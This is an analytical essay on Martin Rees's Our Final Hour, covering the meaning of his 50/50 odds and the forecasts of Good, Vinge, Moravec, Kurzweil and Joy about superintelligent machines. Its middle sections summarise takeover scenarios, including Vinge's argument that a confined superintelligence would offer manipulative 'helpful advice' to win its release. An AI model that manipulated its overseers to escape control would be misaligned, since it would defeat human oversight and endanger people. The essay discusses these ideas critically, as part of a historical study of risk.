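# Superintelligent machines in Martin Rees's Our Final Hour (2003)

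## The book and what its fifty-fifty odds meant

*Our Final Hour* (2003), by the British cosmologist Martin Rees, is about how twenty-first-century technology could wreck civilisation. Rees spent most of his career at Cambridge and held the honorary post of Astronomer Royal from 1995 to 2025. In *Our Fragile Future*, a Vision interview about the book, he said that he had written it "as a generally concerned scientist, not specifically as an astronomer". The dangers he named included superintelligent machines, which far exceed people in all or nearly all intellectual work.

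The book has had several titles. Rees called it *Our Final Century?*, and his article *A planet on the brink of oblivion* (2003) still gave the title with the question mark on 18 April, thirteen days before William Heinemann was due to publish the book in Britain. The publisher deleted the question mark. Basic Books in New York then changed the title to *Our Final Hour*, because "Americans seek instant gratification", as Rees (2014) joked in *The world in 2050 and beyond*. Campbell (2003), in a review of *Our Final Century*, recalled hearing Rees agree on the radio that he should perhaps have added a question mark, although his original title had one. British listings and reviews also give two subtitles. One is "Will the Human Race Survive the Twenty-first Century?" The other, "The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival", was used by the science website Edge (2003) and has done some lasting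 harm to how people remember the book.

In the twentieth century, only the leaders of a few nuclear-armed states could bring down a civilisation. Rees's thesis is that biotechnology and computing will give comparable power to small groups and eventually to individuals, who might use it on purpose or release it by mistake. The American subtitle calls these two dangers "terror" and "error". Rees thought that terror would not require an organised network, since one fanatic with the outlook of the people who write computer viruses would be enough. His examples of error were a fast-spreading pathogen that somebody accidentally creates or releases and a devastating software fault, either of which could happen even in a well-run institution.

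Much of Rees's argument rests on the number of people who could cause a disaster. To illustrate, if a million people each had the means to cause one, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one of them would is about 63 per cent a year. In the extreme case, Rees imagined "millions of independent fingers on the button" of a doomsday machine. He doubted that the world would ever get there, because such a situation might be too unstable to arise, just as a very tall house of cards is too unstable to build. But he expected some individuals to gain the power to match the worst terrorist attacks of the day much sooner, perhaps within a decade. A run of unpreventable attacks, each amplified by the media, might then be enough to make society decay.

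The first chapter on threats, "Technology Shock", covers superintelligent machines and what new science might do to human nature. Rees then looks back at the Cold War and considers whether the world was simply lucky to survive it. The next chapters discuss nuclear and biological terror, laboratory accidents, the sort of people who might cause a disaster and what might restrain them, and whether anyone could or should slow science down. Rees uses asteroids and volcanic supereruptions as a baseline, since the yearly risk from them is no greater now than it was for the Neanderthals. He then covers the damage people do to the environment, followed by the strangest threat in the book, which is that physics experiments that crash atoms together very violently might, on some very unlikely hypotheses, start a chain reaction that consumes the Earth or even tear the fabric of space. The last chapters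 move from particular dangers to the "doomsday argument" (a piece of statistical reasoning about how many people are still to be born), the limits of science, and the spread of life beyond Earth.

### What the odds refer to

In the book's most famous sentence, in the Prologue, Rees wrote that he thought the odds were "no better than fifty-fifty" that "our present civilisation on Earth" would survive to the end of the century. His estimate was about civilisation, which can collapse while most of its people live on.

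When Vision asked Rees whether he was predicting the end of the world, he said no, but he saw a 50 per cent chance that civilisation would suffer a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war. When the interviewer then mentioned "odds of survival", Rees replied that he meant the survival of civilisation and thought it unlikely that everyone would die. He told Newsweek in June 2003, "We won't be wiped out, but there's a severe risk to civilization," in an interview that a forum user reposted as ARTelevision's *Welcome to the World's Final Century!* (2003).

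At least some of humanity, and perhaps most, would survive a civilisational setback, which is a disaster on the scale of a large nuclear war. Extinction would also end civilisation, so Rees's 50 per cent includes it, but he called it unlikely, so it can only be a small part of that figure. The rest is the chance of disasters with survivors, who might rebuild.

The other version of the figure, a 50 per cent chance of human extinction, is nevertheless easy to find. It appears in publishers' blurbs. The British blurb, on the bookseller page QBD's *Will the Human Race Survive the Twenty-First Century?*, gives "our species" only a 50/50 chance, and the synopsis at Blackwell's gives "humanity" the same odds. Walker (2003), in the BBC profile *Sir Martin Rees*, opened with the human race at 50/50 and a few paragraphs later quoted the sentence about civilisation, as if the two were the same. In 2019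 The Economist wrote that Rees had put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at around 50 per cent. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Rees co-founded in Cambridge, reposted that passage on its website as CSER's *The Economist* (2019). Online encyclopaedia entries also repeat the extinction version. Others got it right, including Illing (2018), in *Vox interviews Martin Rees*, who wrote of civilisation's chances.

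Rees applied his fifty-fifty odds only to civilisation, but two nearby passages could understandably lead readers to take them as odds of human extinction. Just after giving the odds, he wrote that technology could this century foreclose life's "human and posthuman future". ("Posthuman" is his word for intelligent beings, organic or electronic, that descend from humans or that humans make, but that are no longer human.) A few pages earlier, he had warned that one person's error with a doomsday machine "could do us all in".

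The Newsweek interview appeared within weeks of the book, which rules out the possibility that Rees was softening an earlier, bleaker claim in his later remarks. Without the interview, that suspicion would be reasonable, since he said in 2014 that he had not thought "we'd wipe ourselves out", and in 2018, in Undark's *On Humanity's Tenuous Future*, he called the end of the species "most unlikely".

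Rees's fifty-fifty odds seem to have no particular basis. When Hulme (2017), in *X-Risks and Human Destiny*, asked him how he had calculated them, he said, "Well, we can't really calculate it," and repeated that he saw at least a 50 percent risk of a very severe setback. He had told Vision that the even odds showed he was "very open-minded" about how the century would go, so they sound more like an admission of ignorance than a measurement.

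In the interview that ARTelevision reposted, Rees said he would make the same sort of assessment if he considered the nuclear threat alone. This also suggests that he did not reach his figure by adding up separate risks. Taken literally, the remark implies a higher total once other threats are included. If nuclear weapons alone carry a 50 per cent risk, and everything else together carries an independent risk of 20 per cent, the combined risk is 60 per cent, and Rees thought the newer threats might prove harder to control than the nuclear one. His phrase "no better than" allows for a higher total. Still, someone adding up risks one by one would probably not get the same figure with and without most of them. In the Prologue, Rees also mentions that some people put the cumulative risk of Armageddon during the Cold War as high as fifty per cent. Perhaps the most natural reading of his own figure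 is that the new century would be at least as dangerous as the Cold War seemed to its more pessimistic veterans.

The estimate covers war, terrorism, accidents and environmental damage together, with no separate figure for superintelligent machines, so it is a mistake to cite it as Rees's estimate of the danger from AI. It is also hard to argue with because Rees gave no calculation for it. Tickell (2003), reviewing the book in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, quoted the odds correctly but doubted them. He had no calculation either, but had "greater faith in human ingenuity and good sense" once people recognise a problem. Rees thought that people who found him too pessimistic were in denial about the growing power of individuals.

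### The intelligence explosion and the singularity

The chapter "Technology Shock" carries the line that a superintelligent machine "could be the last invention humans ever make". This is an echo of the statistician I. J. Good, who worked with the computing pioneer Alan Turing on breaking German codes in the Second World War. The argument behind the line appears in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where "ultraintelligent" means what "superintelligent" means now. It runs as follows:

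1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and it would leave human intelligence far behind.
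5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that the machine is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The idea was older than the paper. In the timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012) found a version by Good from 1959. He also found a 1951 remark by Turing that thinking machines would not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control.

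Step 4 is the most open to challenge, because each machine could improve on the last by a smaller and smaller amount. If the first redesign adds ten points on some scale of ability, the next five, the next two and a half, and so on, the machines will improve forever but never gain more than twenty points in all. An explosion requires the gains to hold steady or grow from one generation to the next, and the definition in step 1 does not guarantee that. Good thought the explosion would follow "unquestionably". He also thought it fairly probable that, if anyone could build a machine with ordinary human intelligence, doubling the cost would make it ultraintelligent, but that is a guess about engineering.

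Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote Good usually leave out the proviso in step 5. Rees's line leaves it out too, and it also drops the word "need". Good's "need" implies that machines will do the inventing from then on, but without that word the sentence can just as well mean that nobody will be left to invent anything. The proviso is odd in any case. Good did not expect people to know how to control such a machine, so they would have to trust the machine's own advice on how to do it.

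Good was not a pessimist about this in 1965. His paper begins with the claim that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, and he thought someone would probably build one before the end of the century. The century ended without one, but his guess that the first such machine would use vast artificial neural circuitry looks rather good today, because artificial neural networks underlie the leading AI systems. He later changed his mind about the benefits. In a 1998 biographical note that Barrat obtained from Good's long-time assistant, Good wrote, in the third person, that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

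Good's argument is about ability and leaves open how fast the explosion would go. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge addressed the speed in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He argued that once minds greater than human ones drive progress, they will create still greater minds in ever shorter times. If one redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of them fits inside two years. Vinge called the event the singularity, the point at which progress becomes too fast for people to follow or predict, so that, in his words, "our models must be discarded". The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word decades earlier, but by Vinge's account he seemed to mean ordinary technical progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.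 Vinge thought such intelligence could come from computers, large networks "waking up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge thought Good had left out the worst part. He wrote that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also did not believe its makers could lock it up. He asked the reader to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Within some years, as the prisoner experiences time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to release. Strict built-in rules would make the machine less able than rivals without them, and competition would favour those rivals. He counted the physical extinction of humanity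 among the possible results.

Vinge accepted that the singularity might never come. Most participants at a 1992 workshop had estimated that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe. If the minority was right, the hardware of the day might have fallen short by a factor of ten billion, and progress in chips could level off long before it closed the gap. But Vinge rejected the idea that people might choose to stop. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first. By the time Rees wrote his book, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had published similar forecasts, and the computer scientist Bill Joy had called for the kind of voluntary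 halt that Vinge thought impossible.

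## What Moravec, Kurzweil and Joy forecast

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to predict when a machine would overtake people, whereas Good and Vinge were mostly concerned with what would happen after that. In two books, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), he estimated how much computing the brain does and used the falling price of computers to work out a date.

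### Moravec's estimate of the brain

Moravec started with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. Scientists understand it better than any other large part of the nervous system, and researchers in robot vision had written programs that do roughly the same job. *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from *Mind Children*, gives the calculation. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each sends about ten results a second, such as whether its patch of the image contains an edge or a movement. A vision program needs at least 100 instructions to produce each result. So the retina does the work of 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or one billion, instructions a second.

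Scaling this up to the whole brain is uncertain. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume, because retinal neurons are unusually small. Moravec compromised on a factor of 10,000 and got 10 trillion instructions a second, about a million times the power of a desk computer of the day. Computing had been getting a thousand times cheaper every twenty years. At that rate, a millionfold improvement would take forty years, and a personal computer would match the brain shortly before 2030.

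For *Robot*, Moravec dropped the compromise and scaled by volume alone, as an online extract, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, shows. This raised his estimate to 100 trillion. His forecast date hardly changed, because computing costs had begun to fall faster. He recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that he had then expected a $1,000 machine to reach the higher figure by about 2030.

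Moravec's date is much less sensitive to error than the estimate of computing power behind it. Scaling by neurons alone would give 1 trillion instructions a second, a hundredth of the figure in *Robot*, yet on the original cost curve a hundredfold difference changes the date by only about 13 years. The estimate would have to be wrong by an enormous factor to move the date much, and it might have been. If the hardware of the early 1990s fell short by a factor of ten billion, as the minority at Vinge's workshop feared, the same curve would put the date at about 2060. Moravec conceded that his figure allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions a second, which is probably too few to simulate a real one. He was betting that an efficient program could reproduce what a group of a thousand neurons does without copying each of them.

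Moravec also checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. The chess chips in IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did work equivalent to about 3 trillion instructions a second, roughly a thirtieth of his estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his own brainpower to chess. This is weak support for the estimate, since a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

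The hardware dates have nevertheless held up well. In 1989 Moravec expected a supercomputer to reach 10 trillion instructions a second in a little over twenty years, and several had done so by the early 2000s. According to his 2004 account, he had also expected a $10,000 computer to be that powerful by 2020 or 2030. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a critical post on the blog Future and Cosmos, mentions an Apple computer costing somewhat over $10,000 that could do 11 trillion calculations a second. In 2025 Nvidia launched a $999 graphics card, the GeForce RTX 5080, which it rates at about 56 trillion, more than half the target for 2030. The calculations in these ratings are not quite the same as the instructions Moravec counted, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

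Moravec expected computer hardware to match the human brain well before robots matched human intelligence. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* he expected the hardware in cheap machines in the 2020s, but in *Rise of the Robots* he had robots only starting to rival human intelligence by 2050. In *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (1995) he described four generations of general-purpose robot. The first, from 2000, would have the brainpower of a reptile and work in factories and then in homes. The second, from 2010, would learn from success and failure. The third, from 2020, would rehearse its actions in a simulated world, and the fourth, from 2030, would reason like people.

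Household robots did not arrive on time, and reasoning programs got good long before they did. Moravec had explained why that might happen. Evolution perfected sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it. He expected the AI industry to have "superb intellectual capabilities" for sale by 2030, which now looks slightly cautious.

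Moravec was wrong about where those capabilities would come from. In 1989 he thought artificial neural networks were best at the kind of learning that slugs do. In *Robot* he had a better idea, that big computers at the factory would work through large sets of training data and the makers would copy the resulting programs into huge numbers of machines. That is close to how companies now make AI models. Yet in the same chapter he asked why anyone would use a $20 million supercomputer to develop one artificial human when real ones are so cheap. The factory plan he had already described would justify the expense, because one round of training can serve millions of customers.

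### Why Moravec welcomed the robots

Moravec accepted that robots could displace people from existence "rather quickly". In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, the synopsis of *Robot*, he wrote that this alarmed him less than it did many others because he thought of the machines as humanity's children, "ourselves in more potent form". He thought people should give them every advantage and then "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

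Moravec argued partly from the limits of biological materials. Neurons switch fewer than a thousand times a second, and protein is stable only in a narrow range of temperatures and pressures, so it is poorly suited to exploring the universe. He thought a genetically engineered superhuman would be just "a second-rate kind of robot". He also thought that culture had long been taking over from genes as the way people pass on what they know, and that robots would complete the shift.

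Moravec did plan for the people left behind. Voters would tax the robot companies to pay everyone a pension, and the retirement age would gradually fall towards birth. The companies' software would have the law built into it, so that they would have no wish to cheat, and law-abiding companies would band together against any that broke the law. People who did not want to retire could become machines. Moravec imagined a robot surgeon that scans the brain one layer at a time and simulates each layer on a computer. The patient can switch back and forth between the tissue and the simulation to check that they feel the same, and the surgeon then removes the tissue. Once the skull is empty, the patient wakes up in a new body.

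Some people in Silicon Valley still hold this hope, though as of December 2026 nobody can upload a mind. Spinney (2026), in *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, described a dinner at which the host told his guests, who all worked in AI, that they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically, because they could upload their minds instead.

The comparison with children carries most of Moravec's case, and I think few parents would recognise it.

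Moravec expected the long-term future to belong to "wild" superintelligences that nobody could constrain. He admitted that the available tools for predicting what they would do were "totally inadequate", so he had little reason to be confident that they would carry on anything people value.

### Kurzweil and accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil, who invented the first reading machine for the blind, expected much the same machines but wanted people to merge with them. He based the dates in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) explained that engineers use the latest technology to build the next, so each improvement speeds up later ones. He argued that any one technology eventually levels off, but as it does, researchers have more reason to find a replacement, as they did when they moved from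 vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits. He traced the growth of computing power per dollar back to the 1890 US census and called it doubly exponential, meaning that the doubling time keeps shrinking. In Moravec's data, the doubling time also fell, from two years in the 1970s to one in the late 1990s.

Kurzweil applies the law only to "information technologies". When critics pointed out that men's razors had gone from one blade to four but not to eight, he replied that shavers are not an information technology, or not yet. This flexible boundary makes the law hard to refute, but his forecast for the price of computing is specific enough to test.

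Kurzweil estimated that the brain has 100 billion neurons, each with about 1,000 connections, and that each connection makes 200 calculations a second. That makes 20 million billion calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's higher figure, and he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2020. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, an article about his predictions, gives the date as 2020 to 2025 and the brain's speed as 20 billion calculations a second, which is a million times too low. In a later timeline, in Computerwoche's *Ray Kurzweil it will be everything*, $1,000 buys half as much computing power in 2020.

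Kurzweil's forecast was wrong in all of these versions. The Apple computer of 2019 fell short of 20 million billion calculations per second by a factor of about 1,800, and it cost more than ten times the forecast price. Nvidia's $999 card of 2025 falls short by a factor of about 350. Even if computing power per dollar doubled every year after that, $1,000 would not buy Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power until 2033 or 2034.

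Kurzweil gives himself much better marks. Of 147 predictions he had made for 2009, he counted 115 as entirely correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning they should come true within a few years, for a total of 86 per cent. He admitted that only three were wrong. Some of the marking is generous. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and his evidence for this included a jacket with many pockets for gadgets. Other misses were small. He had expected a supercomputer to reach 20 million billion calculations a second by 2009, and IBM was due to start running one in 2012. IEEE Spectrum, in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, printed another of his self-assessments, which covered 108 predictions from the same book instead of 147, and found scoring him "a difficult and contentious exercise".

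Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were less accurate. When 34 volunteers judged 105 of them, they found more than half plainly false. Many of the false predictions were about virtual reality. He had expected phone calls to routinely include three-dimensional images, and a fully convincing artificial sense of touch to be widely available.

The forecast Kurzweil cares about most, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, is not yet due. In the test, judges hold written conversations with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet $20,000 on the forecast, under elaborate rules they had negotiated. Kurzweil's side of the bet looks far better in December 2026 than it did then, because chatbots are now so fluent. In his film about the singularity, the machine fails in 2029 and passes in 2033. He argued that his vision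 would still be essentially correct in that case, since his critics had thought him wrong by decades or centuries. That is a fair point about the critics, but it makes his dates hard to prove wrong.

Merging with machines is further off. The Christian Science Monitor reported that Kurzweil expected scanners to be able to capture an entire human brain by 2020 to 2025, and people to be able to copy themselves into computers by the 2030s. Nobody has yet scanned a human brain in nearly enough detail for this, so the lag is more in biology than in computing.

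### Joy and the case for giving up research

Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the American computer maker Sun Microsystems, got his fears from Kurzweil in person. He had spent 25 years building software and chips, so readers could not easily dismiss him as an enemy of technology. His *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) describes how Kurzweil joined him and the philosopher John Searle in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. Kurzweil said that people were going to become robots or fuse with them. Searle objected that robots could not be conscious, which may be true but would not stop them from taking over. Joy had always thought of such things as science fiction, but after reading part of Kurzweil's forthcoming book, which Kurzweil gave him, he felt sure that Kurzweil was understating the danger.

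In the passage of Kurzweil's book that troubled Joy most, machines do everything better than people. People might hand over decisions little by little, because the machines decide better, until nobody can run the system without them and switching them off would amount to suicide. Or a small elite might keep control of the machines and find that it no longer needs everybody else. Kurzweil revealed only on the next page that he was quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the argument.

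Joy described two ways robots could displace people. In the first, robots might outcompete people. Joy quoted Moravec's comparison with South America, where most of the marsupials died out within a few thousand years after the isthmus of Panama rose and let in slightly more efficient mammals from the north. Moravec thought that in a completely free market, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live, but that taxes could prevent this, perhaps for a long while. In the second, people might replace themselves part by part until they had downloaded their minds into machines. Joy doubted that the result would be human in any sense that people understand.

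Joy worried just as much about genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things atom by atom). A nuclear weapon requires rare materials, closely guarded information and large facilities, whereas the new technologies might require only knowledge, and their products could copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once," he wrote, "but one bot can become many." Something that doubles every hour will number more than a trillion within two days, so the number released at the start hardly matters.

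The argument fits engineered germs best, because germs already copy themselves. A robot would need mines, chip factories and power stations to do the same, which gives people many more chances to stop it. Joy's forecast for nanotechnology was premature at best. He thought the breakthrough to "assemblers", machines that could build almost anything from atoms, including copies of themselves, was quite likely within twenty years, but it had not happened by 2020.

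Joy considered other defences before settling on relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Escaping into space would leave most people behind, and the emigrants might take their troubles along. A shield against runaway nanomachines would have to work like an immune system for the whole planet, and it might attack the life it was supposed to protect. His precedent for relinquishment was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without preconditions, followed by the international conventions against biological and chemical weapons. He admitted that compliance would be harder to check this time, since companies all over the world would be doing the work for profit. Inspectors would have to intrude on trade secrets and privacy, and scientists would need a code of ethics and the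 courage to report their colleagues.

The Soviet Union signed the convention on biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to make them, which weakens the precedent. Vinge's objection that a ban merely ensures that someone else develops the technology first applies more strongly to AI than to biological weapons, since a country gains much more from having AI. No government has given up AI research in the years since.

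Joy took his worries to Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer whose knowledge he respected more than anyone's. Hillis told him the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. This is not very reassuring, because people can also get used to depending on machines, just as Kaczynski described.

John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who wrote about how people and organisations take up technology, had a better reply. They argued that Joy had left out society's power to respond. Joy's own essay offers some support for this, since he noted that the public seemed to be rejecting unlabelled genetically modified food. Laws, boycotts and professional rules can change a technology long before it reaches its worst form, so anyone who extrapolates the technology but assumes society won't respond will overstate the danger. This argument works well for harms that build up slowly and visibly,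 but less well for the single irreversible accident that Joy feared most, because nobody would survive to learn from it.

### Where the three disagree

Moravec, Kurzweil and Joy all expected computers to have the raw power of a human brain by about 2030. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be, because Joy largely took the idea from the other two. His own contribution was to accept, because of new work in molecular electronics, that chips would keep improving for another thirty years.

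Kurzweil and Joy were not very far apart on the danger. Joy quoted Kurzweil as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", which still allows a chance of failure of up to a half. Kurzweil added that people had always accused him of being an optimist. Joy compared this with the philosopher John Leslie's estimate of at least a 30 per cent risk of human extinction.

Moravec, Kurzweil and Joy disagreed about what would count as survival. Moravec was content for humanity to die out if its machines went on to achieve greater things. Kurzweil wanted living people to be part of that future by becoming machines themselves. Joy thought that either outcome would mean the loss of humanity, and that near-immortality was not worth the risk.

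Moravec and Joy also disagreed about whether anyone could stop the development of intelligent machines. Moravec considered it inevitable, barring cataclysms, because every step would profit whoever took it. Joy saw the same profits as the main obstacle to relinquishing the technology, but he believed in 2000 that people could still change course if they acted soon.

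## What Rees said about machines, and how much weight he gave them

Rees accepted that superintelligent machines might come, but he put them among the more remote dangers in his book. In the Prologue he wrote that engineered viruses could wipe out populations, that new techniques may change human character, and that "we may even one day be threatened" by nanomachines that copy themselves out of control "or by superintelligent computers". He hedged these last two threats heavily, but stated the danger from viruses bluntly in the same sentence.

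Rees opened the chapter "Technology Shock" with a two-sentence motto. The first sentence warns that science may alter human beings themselves, not just how they live, and the second is the line about the last invention. He discussed the machines a few pages later. Notes posted on Goodreads in 2022 by a reader called Gold Dust list "machines taking over" under page 17, and under pages 16 and 17 a remark that a powerful computer of the day had about the processing power of an insect's brain.

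Applying Moravec's method to the insect comparison gives a date. A human brain has roughly 100,000 times as many neurons as a honeybee's, and a 100,000-fold increase takes about seventeen doublings. If computers doubled in power every eighteen months, they would close the gap in about 25 years, or by 2028, so the comparison is less reassuring than it may sound. When Rees repeated it in a lecture the following year, he gave no date and said only that nature makes its computers in a quite different way.

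### "Probably science fiction"

Rees gave the lecture, *Science in a Complex World*, for Gresham College in London's Guildhall on 8 June 2004. It is probably a fair guide to what he thought when he wrote the book, since he used the insect again, along with the H. G. Wells quotation that opens "Technology Shock". He said that "some rather flaky futurologists", normally found in California, expected technical change to accelerate towards a singularity, after which computers more intelligent than people would take over and make all the new scientific discoveries. He called this "probably science fiction", but added that "we can't be absolutely sure".

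In this version, making such a computer is the last thing that humans "need do". Rees had dropped Good's word "need" in the book and restored it here, but he still left out Good's proviso that the machine be docile. The computers in his summary take over simply because they are more intelligent. He did not discuss why they would want to, or whether their designers could prevent it, although the size of the danger depends on both.

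He also gave no argument against the singularity itself. His general reason to distrust such forecasts was that the biggest innovations are new in kind, so nobody can predict them by extending a trend. One of his examples was a popular science magazine of the 1920s that drew future aeroplanes with wings stacked like the slats of a Venetian blind, on the theory that if two layers of wing were better than one, many would be better still. Kurzweil's curves are open to the same objection. But Rees's other examples were of people who expected too little. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as moonshine, and the founder of IBM supposedly saw a need for only five computers in the whole United States. Together, the examples are a good reason to keep one's mind open, "or at least ajar", as Rees put it, but little reason to say "probably".

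Rees also pointed out that a technology can be possible and still find few buyers. A passage copied out by another Goodreads reviewer gives the examples of supersonic airliners and manned space flight, which had both stagnated after the 1970s. Rees then added mobile broadband, which was spreading slowly in 2002 because few people wanted to surf the internet or watch films on their phones, but demand for it later grew enormously. Weak demand was also not a very promising reason to doubt that superintelligent machines would be built, because Moravec and Vinge had both argued that every step towards them would pay.

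Rees returned to machines much later in the book, in the chapter "The End of Science?", where he considered whether some truths lie beyond human brains. He thought that machines would speed up science, perhaps to the point where only machines could understand the new discoveries. This is a large part of the story he called science fiction a year later. Because the chapter was about the limits of understanding, he had no need to ask whether such machines would be safe.

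### Rees's answer to Joy

Rees took Joy more seriously than the Californians. He told his Guildhall audience that The Times had likened Joy's essay to the Frisch–Peierls memorandum of 1940, which alerted governments to the possibility of atomic bombs. He thought that computers taking over still seemed "rather like science fiction", but his case against relinquishment did not depend on this. It would hold, if it holds at all, even if Joy was right about the danger:

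1. Most discoveries can serve both good and ill.
2. Researchers cannot foresee the uses. The inventors of the laser did not expect surgeons to repair retinas with it, and the physicist who discovered X-rays was not looking for a way to see through flesh.
3. So nobody can give up the dangerous science and carry on with the rest. Only a blanket ban would be safe, and that would paralyse science and cost people all its benefits.
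4. Even if every country agreed on a ban, it might be as hard to enforce as the drug laws, because science is international and the commercial pressures are strong.

Rees said that Joy had advocated "fine-grained relinquishment". Joy's essay calls for relinquishment but does not describe it as "fine-grained". The full phrase is better known from Kurzweil, who used it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) for a milder proposal. He wanted researchers to give up particular products, such as nanomachines that can copy themselves in the open environment, and to continue with the rest of the field.

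This difference makes Rees's third step work much better against Joy than against Kurzweil. Joy wanted to limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, and nobody knows in advance where knowledge will lead. Banning a specified product requires far less foresight. Governments outlawed biological weapons without predicting every use of microbiology, and they could in principle outlaw machines above some level of ability without predicting every use of computer science.

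The comparison with drugs fits some technologies better than others. Drug laws fail largely because drugs are cheap to make and easy to hide, and the same could soon be true of engineered germs. Inspectors would have a better chance of finding a machine that needs one of Moravec's $20 million supercomputers. But Moravec expected the same computing power to cost $1,000 within a few decades, and the comparison would then fit machines well too.

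Reviewers mostly shared Rees's doubts about bans. Tickell thought strict control of scientists and engineers would be practical in only a few cases. Universe Today's *Book Review* took Rees to mean that for every country that banned genetic research, another would gladly support it, which is much the same as Vinge's objection. The physicist Robert Park, in Issues in Science and Technology's *End of the world?* (2003), added that caution also harms people. He argued that if HIV had appeared a decade earlier, doctors could not have identified the infection before patients developed the full symptoms of AIDS, and the epidemic would have been far worse.

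Rees was willing to accept ordinary risks, such as the exploding boilers that killed hundreds of people in the early days of steam. But he wanted researchers to be cautious about experiments that create conditions with no precedent in nature, that could release a dangerous pathogen, or that carry a small chance of catastrophe. He said that even a small probability is unacceptable if the risk is global.

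Taken literally, this rule covers a superintelligent machine at least as well as it covers a particle collider. Such a machine has no precedent in nature, and Rees had just granted that nobody could be sure that computers would not take over. But he didn't apply the rule to computers. He also left it unclear who would enforce it, after arguing that worldwide rules are nearly unenforceable. Instead, he suggested steering effort towards the sciences that pose the least risk and relying on scientists' consciences. He compared scientists who are indifferent to the fruits of their research with parents who don't care what becomes of their teenage children. His model was Joseph Rotblat, one of the atomic scientists who campaigned for arms control after the war. Joy had also asked for a code of ethics, so their views on this point were similar.

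### How much of the book is about machines

Rees can hardly have given machines more than a small fraction of the book. The American edition runs to 188 pages from the Prologue to the Epilogue. "Technology Shock" fills 16 of them, and machines are only one of its subjects. The two chapters on terror, error and the people who might cause them fill 32 pages, and the chapter on extreme physics experiments fills 20. Page counts are a crude measure, however, and machines also appear outside "Technology Shock", in a passage of "The End of Science?"

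Shorter versions of the argument are better evidence of how much weight machines had in it. Rees's newspaper article of April 2003 reuses much of the Prologue, including the sentence about viruses and human character, but omits the clause about nanomachines and superintelligent computers. The article does warn of "cyber" threats, by which he meant people who attack computer networks, much as the writers of computer viruses already did. The only advanced machines in it are "exotic" ones that might one day help to spread life through the galaxy. The Basic Books blurb kept the viruses, the nanomachines and the physics experiments but left out the computers. Penguin, which now sells the British edition, lists asteroids, disease, nanobots and the Large Hadron Collider.

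When Vision asked Rees whether he was hopeful, he even counted computing among the reasons for optimism. He called miniaturisation and information technology, the fastest-moving technologies, "benign" because they let people live better without using more raw materials. In the Guildhall he said the same, but added that even these advances would have a dark side, and gave biological weapons as his example.

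### The bet on a million deaths

In 2002 Rees also made a public bet, which he repeats in the book, that by 2020 "an instance of bioerror or bioterror will have killed a million people". Turney (2003), in *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, gave the stake as $1,000 and reported that Rees hoped to lose but expected to collect. Campbell thought it very likely that Rees would win. The version on Long Bets, the website for public wagers that also hosts Kurzweil's bet with Kapor, refers to a million "casualties" in a single event. That condition is easier to satisfy, since casualties can include people who fall ill and recover.

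The psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side of the bet. Covid-19 killed more than a million people before the end of 2020, so Rees wins if the virus escaped from a laboratory and Pinker wins if it passed to people from animals. The bet still has no clear winner, because in June 2025 an advisory group to the World Health Organization reported that the available evidence favoured an animal origin but that it could not rule out a laboratory leak.

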